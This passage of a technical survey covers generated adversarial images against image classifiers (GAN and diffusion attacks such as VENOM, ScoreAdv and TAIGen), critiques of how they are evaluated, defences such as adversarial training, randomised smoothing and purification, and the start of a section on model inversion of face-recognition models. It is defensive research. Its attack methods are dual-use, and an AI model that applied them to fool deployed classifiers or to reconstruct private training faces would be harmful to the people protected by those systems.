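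A perturbation attack can reach similar success rates with a larger budget, but the changes become obvious. Raising the PGD budget to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. When people saw an adversarial image next to an unmodified one and were asked which was artificial, they identified the PGD images in 92.9% and 87.6% of cases, and the synthesised ones in 76.8% and 78.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the synthesised digits were also fairly easy to spot.

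The attack also worked against classifiers defended by adversarial training. For these tests, the researchers chose the wrong label in advance and made 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong labels. People confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of the images that fooled the MNIST classifier from Mądry's group, 84.2% for a classifier of house numbers and 91.1% for one that sorted celebrity photographs by gender. Perturbation attacks on the same classifiers had success rates of 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%. Song and colleagues caution against comparing these rates directly, because the perturbation attacks could make only small changes to an image and could succeed with any wrong label.

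### Transfer to other classifiers

To test whether the attack transferred, Song and colleagues took the images that had fooled the Mądry classifier, removed those that people had rejected, and gave the rest to five other MNIST classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | On synthesised digits | On synthesised digits with noise of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
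| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues call this "moderate transferability", which overstates the result for the images without noise, since three of the five classifiers still classified more than 92% of them correctly. With noise, accuracy fell much further for four of the five, including a drop of 35.2 percentage points for Kolter and Wong's classifier. The noise limit of 0.3 is as large as the usual perturbation budget for MNIST and three times the budget in the certificates. Much of the transfer therefore seems to come from an ordinary perturbation added to the synthesised digit.

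### Retraining the generator against one target

Song and colleagues leave the generator as it is and search for suitable codes. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, change the generator itself, so that almost any code produces an adversarial image. They start with a GAN trained in the ordinary way and continue its training with an extra term:

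$$l_{\text{untargeted}} = f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c \ne y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

This is the target's score for the intended class $y$ minus its highest score for any other class. It is negative when the target mislabels the generated image $\hat{x}$.

Simply adding this term to the GAN's loss works badly because the two pull in opposite directions. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients while training a GAN from scratch. The cosine of that angle approached −1, which means that a step towards fooling the target was a step away from realism. They reduced the conflict in three ways:

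- They trained the GAN to make realistic images before introducing the target.
- They multiplied transformed versions of the two losses instead of adding them, and made the reward for fooling the target level off once it had mislabelled an image.
- They applied the combined loss only in a random share of the training steps and used the ordinary GAN loss in the rest.

Crowd workers confirmed the intended digit for 80% of the images that Kolter and Wong's classifier mislabelled. The images also differed substantially from the training set. Even for ten that looked similar to real digits, the nearest training image differed by 0.838 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

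Once the generator is ready, it makes each new image in one pass. Song and colleagues' search takes 100 to 500 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks. From this, Dunn and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times, but they leave out the time spent retraining. As with AdvGAN, the attacker saves time only by making many images for the same target.

Retraining also lets the attacker respond to a defence. Dunn and colleagues ran repeated rounds in which they retrained the generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training set, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. After thirty rounds, over 80% of the images from a newly retrained generator still fooled the classifier. The same kind of adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, whose generator never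 changes.

However, the 80% in this experiment is an automatic count. Crowd workers judged only the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier and an undefended one, so some of the later images may have fooled the classifier because they no longer showed the intended digit.

Dunn and colleagues also applied the method to BigGAN, a generator of ImageNet-style photographs. After 40 training steps, ResNet-152 gave over 99% of the generated images a label other than the intended one. About 100 steps were typically enough to get one particular wrong label for more than 10% of images. But the Inception Score, an automatic measure of how recognisable and varied images are, typically fell from 70 to 12. Because no humans labelled the images and quality fell so much, these percentages are weak evidence of how many images were valid adversarial examples.

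### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which trains more stably and usually draws better images. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue 50 papers and distinguish six roles that a diffusion model can have in an attack:

- **Trained generator.** The attacker trains the diffusion model to produce adversarial inputs.
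- **Frozen model with altered latents.** The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches over its latent code, often starting from the code of a real photograph.
- **Frozen model with guidance.** The attacker adds a signal from the target while the model removes noise.
- **Off-the-shelf inference.** The attacker samples from an existing model without any further training.
- **Renderer.** The model only draws a picture that another part of the attack has planned.
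- **Victim.** The diffusion model is itself the target.

Guidance makes use of the fact that a diffusion model builds an image gradually. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, first let the model take an ordinary denoising step towards the class $y$ that people should see. The result is a slightly clearer image $u$. They then move it towards the wrong label:

$$u' = u + a\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_u \log f(w \mid u)$$

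Here $f(w \mid u)$ is the target's probability for the wrong label $w$, and its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise that probability. The attacker sets the strength of the pull, $a$, which is 0.3 in the experiments. The factor $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise at step $t$. It usually shrinks as the picture becomes clear, which weakens the pull. If $a$ is 0.3, $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.01 and the gradient at a pixel is 2, the pixel's value changes by 0.006.

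The attack makes up to 1,000 small changes to the image. The denoising step after each change can remove whatever looks like noise, so what remains tends to look like part of the picture. ScoreAdv runs the whole process three times, adjusting the initial noise after each run. It can also copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the image at every step.

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, use a similar update with Stable Diffusion, a public model that draws pictures from text prompts. The user describes the picture in words and chooses the wrong label. Instead of the latest gradient $g_t$ alone, VENOM follows a running average:

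$$v_t = \beta v_{t+1} + (1-\beta) g_t$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, half of each guidance step comes from the new gradient and half from earlier ones. VENOM also turns the guidance off once the target model gives the wrong label, and turns it on again if further denoising restores the right one. With both refinements, the images were much closer to those that Stable Diffusion generates without an attack, and the success rate hardly changed.

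*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) interferes in only 3 to 20 denoising steps, around the point where the noise begins to settle into a particular image. It starts from a real photograph and keeps its changes within an $L_\infty$ budget, so judged by distance from the original, it is a perturbation attack that uses a diffusion model. The paper calls it black-box, but the attacker needs one classifier's gradients to prepare images for attacking others.

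The table gives results on ImageNet classes. The "source classifier" is the one whose gradients guided the attack.

| Attack | Starting point | Success on source classifier | Success on other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | Random noise and a text prompt | 99.18% (ResNet-50) | 34.98% to 50.80% (three undefended models) |
| ScoreAdv | 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 97.6% (ResNet-50) | 51.20% on average (nine models) |
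| TAIGen | ImageNet photographs | 68.8% (ResNet-34) | 60.6% to 96.4% (seven models) |

For comparison, PGD examples made on ResNet-50 succeeded in 23.81% of cases on average against the same nine models as ScoreAdv.

TAIGen had a higher success rate against four of the seven other networks (MNASNet, ShuffleNet, SqueezeNet and VGG) than against its source classifier. Roy and colleagues suggest that the images preserve some features the source classifier relies on. Another possible reason is that the small networks with the highest rates, such as ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, also misclassify photographs that have passed through a diffusion model without being attacked. The ImageNet comparison doesn't include such images, so it can't separate the two effects.

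TAIGen's clearest advantage is speed. Roy and colleagues report that it takes 12 seconds per image, or 6.6 if it stops at the first success, compared with 125 seconds for an earlier diffusion attack. They took the 125-second figure from the earlier attack's paper, so the hardware may differ.

None of these three attacks works from queries alone, and that is typical. Alotaibi and Ahmed list 18 diffusion attacks on image models, of which nine are white-box and eight use a substitute model or partial access. They list the remaining one, ScoreAdv, as both white-box and black-box, but its black-box tests transfer adversarial images from a classifier whose gradients the attacker has.

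### How the papers measure image quality

The diffusion papers judge their images mainly with automatic scores:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better.
- LPIPS compares two images using a neural network's internal features, and lower means more alike.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel in decibels, and higher means more alike.

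VENOM's FID of 14.49 is not comparable with ScoreAdv's 44.93. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues compared VENOM's images with unattacked Stable Diffusion images, while Huang and Tang used ImageNet photographs for ScoreAdv. Each attack had the best FID of the methods compared in its own paper.

ScoreAdv's average PSNR of 30.8 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of about 7 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. The tested images therefore stayed close to real photographs, which makes their labels more credible, but the test did not involve synthesis from scratch.

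The abstract of the TAIGen paper claims a PSNR above 30 decibels on every dataset. But in the paper's test on celebrity faces, the settings that succeeded almost every time reached only 28.4 and 29.2 decibels. A setting that reached 30.8 decibels succeeded in 77.8% of cases.

### Confirming the true label

None of these scores establishes what an image shows. If synthesis favours the wrong label too strongly, an image meant to show a 3 can end up showing an 8. The target model then correctly classifies it as an 8, but an automatic count records a successful attack.

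Even with a good generator, many apparent successes can be false, because the attacker keeps only the images that the target labels differently from the intended digit. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and the target misclassifies 1% of the correct drawings. Among 1,000 images, there will be about ten wrong drawings and ten real errors by the target, so about half of the apparent successes are the generator's mistakes.

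Dunn and colleagues measured this effect with their GAN. Of the images that the target model seemed to misclassify, crowd workers confirmed the intended digit for only 66% before retraining, compared with 80% after. Dunn and colleagues also cite a digit generator by Sharif and colleagues (2019), whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% once its makers kept only digits that people could probably read.

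Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to rival diffusion attacks. They say that two of them, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, gave invalid images in nearly half of cases, and that a fair comparison would need human inspection. Their figures for SD-NAE support this objection. It succeeded on 55.15% of images against ResNet-50, its source classifier, and on 57.33% and 61.51% against two networks it did not use. An attack that does better on networks it did not use may be producing images that no longer show the intended object.

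The VENOM researchers conclude that success on the source classifier is the only reliable measure. That doesn't follow, because an attack also counts as successful when the image itself has changed class. VENOM's 99.18% success rate has this weakness. ResNet-50 correctly classified only 72% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated without any attack, even after the researchers had removed more than half of ImageNet's labels as ambiguous. The remaining 28% were probably a mix of poorly generated images and ordinary errors by ResNet-50.

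An automatic check of the content isn't conclusive either. On a CLIP-based measure of how well a picture matches its description, VENOM's images scored 0.8789 and AdvDiffuser's scored 0.8765, although Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues considered nearly half of AdvDiffuser's images invalid.

The starting point can also change the results greatly. AdvDiffuser's success rate against ResNet-50 was 31.38% in the VENOM paper, which rebuilt the attack on Stable Diffusion and started from noise, and 91.4% in the ScoreAdv paper, which worked from photographs.

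Of the attacks described in detail here, only Song and colleagues' attack and Dunn and colleagues' attack on MNIST have success rates based on human labels. The main evaluations of VENOM, ScoreAdv and TAIGen use automatic scores, as do Dunn and colleagues' ImageNet results. The lack of human labels matters most for VENOM, because the other two diffusion attacks stay close to photographs whose labels are known.

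Cost alone doesn't explain the gap. Song and colleagues collected 100,000 judgements for their test on certified classifiers, while five judgements for each of VENOM's 2,330 images would total 11,650. Untrained people find ImageNet's classes harder to name than digits, which is partly why Song and colleagues chose the datasets they did. But a researcher could show workers a few reference photographs of the intended class and ask only whether the new picture belongs to it.

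## Why does protection against small perturbations not cover synthesised inputs?

A classifier with two input features can show the problem. Suppose the true members of a class lie on a curve, at the points $(z, z^2)$, where $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The classifier accepts points whose first coordinate is at most 2 and wrongly rejects every member whose first coordinate is larger.

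An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 can't flip the classification of any member with $z$ below 1.9, because its first coordinate stays below 2. About 97.1% of members are therefore safe from this attack. Another 0.6% lie between 1.9 and 2, where the attack works. The remaining 2.3% lie above 2, and the classifier gets them wrong even without an attack.

An attacker who knows how members arise can look for that 2.3% directly. The formula $(z, z^2)$ is a perfect generator, so the attacker can raise $z$ until the classifier rejects the result. At $z = 3$ this gives (3, 9), a true member. Random draws would also find such a point after about 44 attempts on average. Every member the classifier accepts differs from (3, 9) by at least 5 in some coordinate, which is 50 times the budget, so no perturbation attack could reach (3, 9) from any of them.

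A different classifier could have the reverse weakness. Suppose it accepts a point only if the second coordinate is within 0.01 of the curve. It classifies every member correctly, and a search over $z$ finds no errors. But adding 0.02 to any member's second coordinate makes the classifier reject it, although people would see no real difference.

### Errors on and off the natural data

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) study these two weaknesses in image classifiers. They assume that natural images form a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. In the two-feature example, the manifold is the curve.

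To find out where perturbation attacks move an image, they built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Since they knew exactly how each image was generated, they could search for the legitimate letter closest to any adversarial example. For PGD examples with a budget of 0.3, the closest letter was almost always the original, which means the attack had moved the image off the manifold of legitimate letters at nearly a right angle.

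They then attacked along the manifold by changing the latent code:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} J(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\ y)$$

Here $z$ is the code of a real image, $\zeta$ changes each entry of $z$ by at most $\eta = 0.3$, and $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator that turns a code into an image. On handwritten characters, this attack made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, while PGD added what looks like random noise.

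Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. As more training data lowered the test error, the attack along the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of PGD hardly changed. They conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary errors, which an attacker finds deliberately instead of by chance.

The evidence is strongest for the typeface data, where the manifold is known. For other datasets, the researchers had to learn it with a generator. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and most of the examples generated for celebrity faces weren't very realistic. The researchers also relied on a separate generator for each class to keep the true label, an approach with the same weakness as the unchecked attacks in the previous section.

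In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain errors off the manifold differently. They argue that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that people don't use and that small changes can destroy. In one experiment, they altered each training image so that a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored it under that label. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real members of the class.

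Later papers dispute how general this explanation is:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the features are useful outside ordinary supervised training, and finds them much less useful for models that learn without labels.
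- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of model weights.

The accounts by Stutz's and Ilyas's groups are compatible about where an attack ends up, because an attacker can take a pattern that is predictive in natural images and add it in a combination that no natural image contains. But the accounts lead to different expectations about accuracy. If non-robust features help with classification, a model that ignores them should make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Stutz and colleagues instead think robust models lose accuracy mainly because they have more to learn, and report that 1.5 to 2 times as much training data made up the loss on their typeface data.

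Figures from larger models are closer to the first expectation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where it had accuracy figures for the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and budget. The gap remained even though many of the robust models had trained on extra data. However, the comparison mixes training methods, so it can't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

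An attacker who synthesises inputs is helped more by the size of the accuracy loss on ordinary images than by its cause, because a search over latent codes might find any of the extra mistakes. Training against perturbations can therefore increase errors on the manifold of ordinary images while reducing errors just off it.

### When the true label changes and the model's does not

Enlarging the budget to cover synthesised inputs can force the classifier to accept inputs that don't belong to the class. In the two-feature example, reaching (3, 9) from the accepted member (2, 4) takes a budget of 5. A classifier that keeps its answer throughout that range must also accept (2, −1), which is far from the curve.

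*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this happens with real classifiers at perturbation budgets already in use. It studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which change what people see but leave the model's answer the same. One example turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels.

The automated attack doesn't use the target model. For each digit, it finds the training image of a different digit that is most similar after small rotations and shifts, and uses that image to guide the change. The evaluation used 100 examples for each setting, and an example counted as a success if more than 70% of human judges agreed on a new label. Some other examples were made by hand.

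| Largest change per pixel | People changed their label, automated attack | People changed their label, handmade examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested the examples on an MNIST classifier certified to keep its correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. It disagreed because it kept the original label, as the certificate required, even though the changes had turned the image into a different digit.

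Better distance measures could help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A classifier could then label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Their account extends that of Ilyas and colleagues. Models that react too strongly to input changes use features that are too brittle, and models that react too little use "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but not in the wider task. Their results also support a point made by Stutz and colleagues, who reject a theoretical argument for a conflict between accuracy and robustness because the attacker in that argument may change the true label. A perturbation budget is a useful test only if perturbations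 within it leave the true label unchanged.

### What adversarial training promises

Adversarial training tries to find parameters that give a low loss even on the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\ x_n+\delta,\ y_n)$$

The defender runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, adjusts the model to lower its loss on the altered images, and then repeats the process on the next batch with the updated model. Stutz and colleagues used 40 attack steps for each adversarial image, so each one took 41 gradient computations instead of one. They trained on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered images.

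Adversarial training with PGD doesn't guarantee robustness on any particular input, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation and a low loss on the training images doesn't ensure a low loss on new ones.

Adversarial training also adds little coverage of the parts of the manifold that the training set leaves out. With 100 random members of the two-feature class, there is a one in ten chance that none has $z$ above 2. Even if the highest value is exactly 2, training with a budget of 0.1 includes no examples beyond 2.1, while the search over $z$ can go further.

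### What a certificate promises

A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget. Some methods obtain one by calculating limits on how far each layer's output can move. Another method, randomised smoothing, can turn any classifier into one with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

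The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label under noise, $p_B$ is that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and not with complete certainty.

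The radius of 0.64 is measured in $L_2$ and the usual budget of 8/255 in $L_\infty$, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by about 3/255 makes an $L_2$ change of 0.64. The certificate therefore can't rule out an $L_\infty$ attack with the usual budget.

The certificate also doesn't prove that the label is right. In the two-feature example, (3, 9) is two standard deviations beyond the classifier's limit when $\sigma = 0.5$, so about 97.7% of its noisy copies are rejections. With two possible answers, the formula gives a radius of 1. This proves that the smoothed classifier rejects (3, 9) and everything within a distance of 1, even though (3, 9) is a true member.

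On a test set, researchers have the true labels and can count only the certificates for correct answers, as Tramèr's group did for the MNIST classifier. But a service that receives a newly synthesised image has no true label for it, and a certificate guarantees only that the classifier would give nearby images the same answer.

### The best scores on RobustBench

Protection within a budget has improved substantially on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy in April 2026 was 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the model Mądry's group published in 2018 and zero for a model with ordinary training. The best model was 93.68% accurate without an attack, so perturbations made it misclassify about another fifth of all test images.

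| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12%, AutoAttack only | 78.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 87.28%, AutoAttack only | 95.51% |

The last two rows come from Bunzel and are for models that use MeanSparse, an addition to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Both scores may be too high. On the CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$ test, MeanSparse seemed to raise the leading model's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence, lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the apparent score was 44.78%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 42.25%, again below the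 original model's score.

Other entries have fallen further. A defence based on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators tried attacks prepared on the model it was built from. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. Testing a defence with unusual components therefore requires an attack designed around them.

Proven robustness remains much lower. The leaderboard lists one $L_\infty$ model on CIFAR-10 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of only 44.73% without an attack. AutoAttack's estimate of the same model's robust accuracy is 32.64%, so the proof is nearly as tight as it could be, and the low figure is due to the model itself.

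Generated images contributed to the recent progress. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million of them as well as on real images. More images cover more of the manifold, and adversarial training protects the area around each one. The leaderboard still doesn't measure how well a model withstands an attacker who searches over latent codes for inputs it misclassifies.

### Rebuilding the input before classification

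If perturbation attacks push images off the manifold, a defender could try to move them back before classifying them. This is adversarial purification. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) does it with a generator trained on ordinary images:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The defender searches for the latent code $z^*$ whose generated image $G(z^*)$ is closest to the input $x$, usually from several random starting points, and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. This should remove the perturbation because the generator was never trained to produce it.

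On the two-feature curve, purification repairs a perturbation well. Suppose the attacker moves the member (1.95, 3.80) to (2.05, 3.80), which the classifier rejects. Purification moves it to the closest point on the curve, about (1.96, 3.82), which the classifier accepts. But the synthesised member (3, 9) is already on the curve, so purification leaves it unchanged and the classifier still rejects it.

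DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, enough to mask a small perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. It faces the same difficulty with an image from a good generator, since the reconstruction should closely resemble an input that already looks natural. The random noise might move some synthesised images back across the decision boundary, but the method isn't designed to do that.

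Consistent with this, Roy and colleagues claim that purification worked less well against TAIGen, their diffusion-based attack, than against the other attacks they compared. However, TAIGen starts from photographs, so this is weaker evidence about images made from scratch.

Purification also turned out to be less effective against perturbations than its first tests suggested. An attacker needs the gradient through the whole defence, and a search or a long denoising process makes that hard to compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this with two techniques:

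- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the awkward part with a simple function when computing the gradient. A purifier returns roughly what it receives, so the attacker can treat it as if it returned its input unchanged.
- **Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

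With BPDA, they defeated Defense-GAN on 45% of MNIST images. As Stutz and colleagues summarise the wider re-evaluation, only adversarial training proved effective.

DiffPure's measured robustness also fell under a stronger attack. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was about 71% at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) combined PGD with EOT and a better approximation of the gradient, and the figure for the same type of classifier fell to about 47%. DiffAttack, which Roy and colleagues also describe, disrupts the reconstruction at intermediate steps.

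Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the idea behind the defence. They argue that a gradient attack can steer the diffusion model itself, so that purification produces an adversarial image instead of a clean one. They also point out that earlier tests purified each image only once. An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, and purification uses different random noise each time. If the defence fails on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A majority vote over several purified copies helped, but they report attacks that defeat this version too.

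### Classifiers built from generative models

A defender can also use the generative model as the classifier. Such a classifier estimates how likely the image would be under each label and chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \ p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the image within class $y$ and $p(y)$ is how common that class is. An input that is unlikely under every label can be rejected as suspicious.

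Rejecting unusual inputs has an advantage over purification in the two-feature example. A model that has learned the whole curve would recognise that (3, 9) lies on it. But a normal distribution makes $z = 3$ about 90 times less likely than $z = 0$, so a strict rejection rule might still throw the point out. The model also has few training examples from that part of the curve.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, found that generative classifiers resisted perturbations better than ordinary ones and could detect many attacks. Adaptive attacks later defeated their defence. Finding an attack took manual work because the attack had to change the label while keeping the estimated probability high.

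More recent versions use a diffusion model. They add noise to the image and check which label helps the model predict that noise most accurately. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reported a robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the best result on RobustBench. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Chen's group ran its own evaluation. There is also reason for caution because DiffPure's first figures looked strong too.

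RobustBench restricts defences that contain randomness or run a search for each input, because these features can make particular attacks fail without making the model more robust. Defences with a proof of robustness are exempt. Most purifiers and diffusion classifiers are therefore missing from the leaderboard, which makes it harder to compare them with adversarial training.

A good generative classifier might protect against both kinds of attack, since it has to model the data manifold as well as the area around it. But the evaluations described here test it only against perturbations, so they provide no evidence that it resists an attacker who searches with a different or better generator.

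### A contest without a perturbation budget

Song and colleagues' attack on two certified classifiers, described in the previous section, is one of the few direct tests of the same defence against both kinds of attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest that would have provided many more such tests.

The defending model had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers had full access to it and could submit any image, made by any method. An image counted only if every human judge agreed that it was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. One confident mistake on such an image would break the defence.

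The defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Abstaining made the task more realistic, because a defence only had to avoid confident mistakes, not classify every strange image. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attack.

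The contest was to follow a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two searched for small pixel changes, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The organisers listed two undefended models as a starting point. The scores cover the 80% of images on which each model was most confident.

| Undefended model | Ordinary images | Rotations and shifts | Two pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on bird and bicycle pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% and 8.0% |
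| Trained first on ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.2% | 1.6% and 4.0% |

The first row comes from Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page and the second from a copy of that page kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. They are a small example of how protection against one attack can be unrelated to protection against another. Training first on ImageNet nearly doubled accuracy under rotations and shifts, but the model did slightly worse against both pixel attacks.

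The main contest apparently never began. Google said it would start once defenders had conclusively solved the warm-up, but a copy of the project page from November 2024, more than six years after the launch, still described the warm-up as underway. It seems that nobody won and no prize was paid. The field is therefore left without a defence that has survived an open test of this kind, though this doesn't prove that the task is impossible, since researchers may simply have lost interest.

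A later competition, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), did use human judges in its final stage, who checked whether each altered image kept the original's meaning and was of high quality. The contest went beyond small pixel changes, but competitors started from supplied photographs, so it didn't test synthesis from scratch. It also ranked attacks, whereas Brown's contest was meant to find a defence that lasted.

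### Training on synthesised attacks

If adversarial training works for perturbations, a defender could use synthesised inputs in the same way. Stutz and colleagues tried this by replacing the inner search over pixels with a search over latent codes:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \ \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} J(\theta,\ \mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta),\ y_n)$$

For the two-feature class, this kind of training directly addresses the first classifier's mistake. The search starts from known members and moves towards members that the classifier rejects, which the defender adds to the training set with the correct label. With enough rounds, or a wide enough search, the classifier would learn the correct label for points such as (3, 9).

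On the typeface data, the training clearly reduced errors on new images, especially when the training set was small. The benefit was smaller for handwritten characters and nearly disappeared for clothing, where the generator matched real images less well. In both cases, searching over known changes such as rotation and scaling instead recovered much of the benefit, and worked better than applying the same changes at random.

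Training on the manifold did not replace protection against ordinary perturbations. When Stutz and colleagues combined the two kinds of adversarial training, the model was more accurate on new images but less robust to perturbations than with perturbation training alone. The two-feature example suggests why training on the manifold can't be enough by itself. The classifier that accepts only points within 0.01 of the curve makes no mistakes on the curve, so a search over $z$ never finds an example that would correct it.

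Protection against one generator may not extend to the next, either. Dunn and colleagues' repeated retraining suggests this, although it relied on automatic counts.

Training on synthesised inputs therefore seems to generalise to new natural images when the generator is accurate, but there is little evidence that it generalises to an attacker who uses a different generator. A defender can test for this by keeping at least one generator out of training, letting the attacker retrain that generator against the finished model, and having people label the images that fool it.

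## Can a generator reveal the data a model was trained on?

A face-recognition model is a classifier whose labels are people's names. Its owner trains it on photographs of those people and may have promised to keep the photographs private. In model inversion, an attacker who has the model but not the photographs tries to find out what a named person looks like by producing an image that resembles the training data. The harm is a loss of privacy rather than a wrong label.

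In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, did this with a search over pixels. They started from a blank image and used gradient descent to minimise

$$c(x) = 1 - f_t(x)$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to person $t$. Each round changes the pixels slightly to raise that probability, for up to 5,000 rounds. A targeted perturbation attack follows much the same gradient, but inversion has no original photograph and no budget.

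The attack was tested on 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people. Crowd workers saw each reconstruction beside five real faces and either picked the person it showed or answered that none matched. When the attack targeted softmax regression, which extends the logistic classifier to many labels, workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five. The attack produced only faint outlines against a network with one hidden layer, and even blurrier faces against one with two.

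Softmax regression is easy to invert because it has one weight per pixel for each person. The gradient is the person's own weights minus an average of everyone's, which already looks something like a portrait. Deep networks have no such template, and when Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of pixel search on three deep face-recognition networks in *The Secret Revealer*, a separate classifier did not recognise the intended person in any of the resulting images. The images were meaningless patterns, but the attacked networks still assigned them to the right names. A network trained only on faces has never had to reject other images, so the search can raise the intended person's probability without producing a face.

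### Searching among realistic faces

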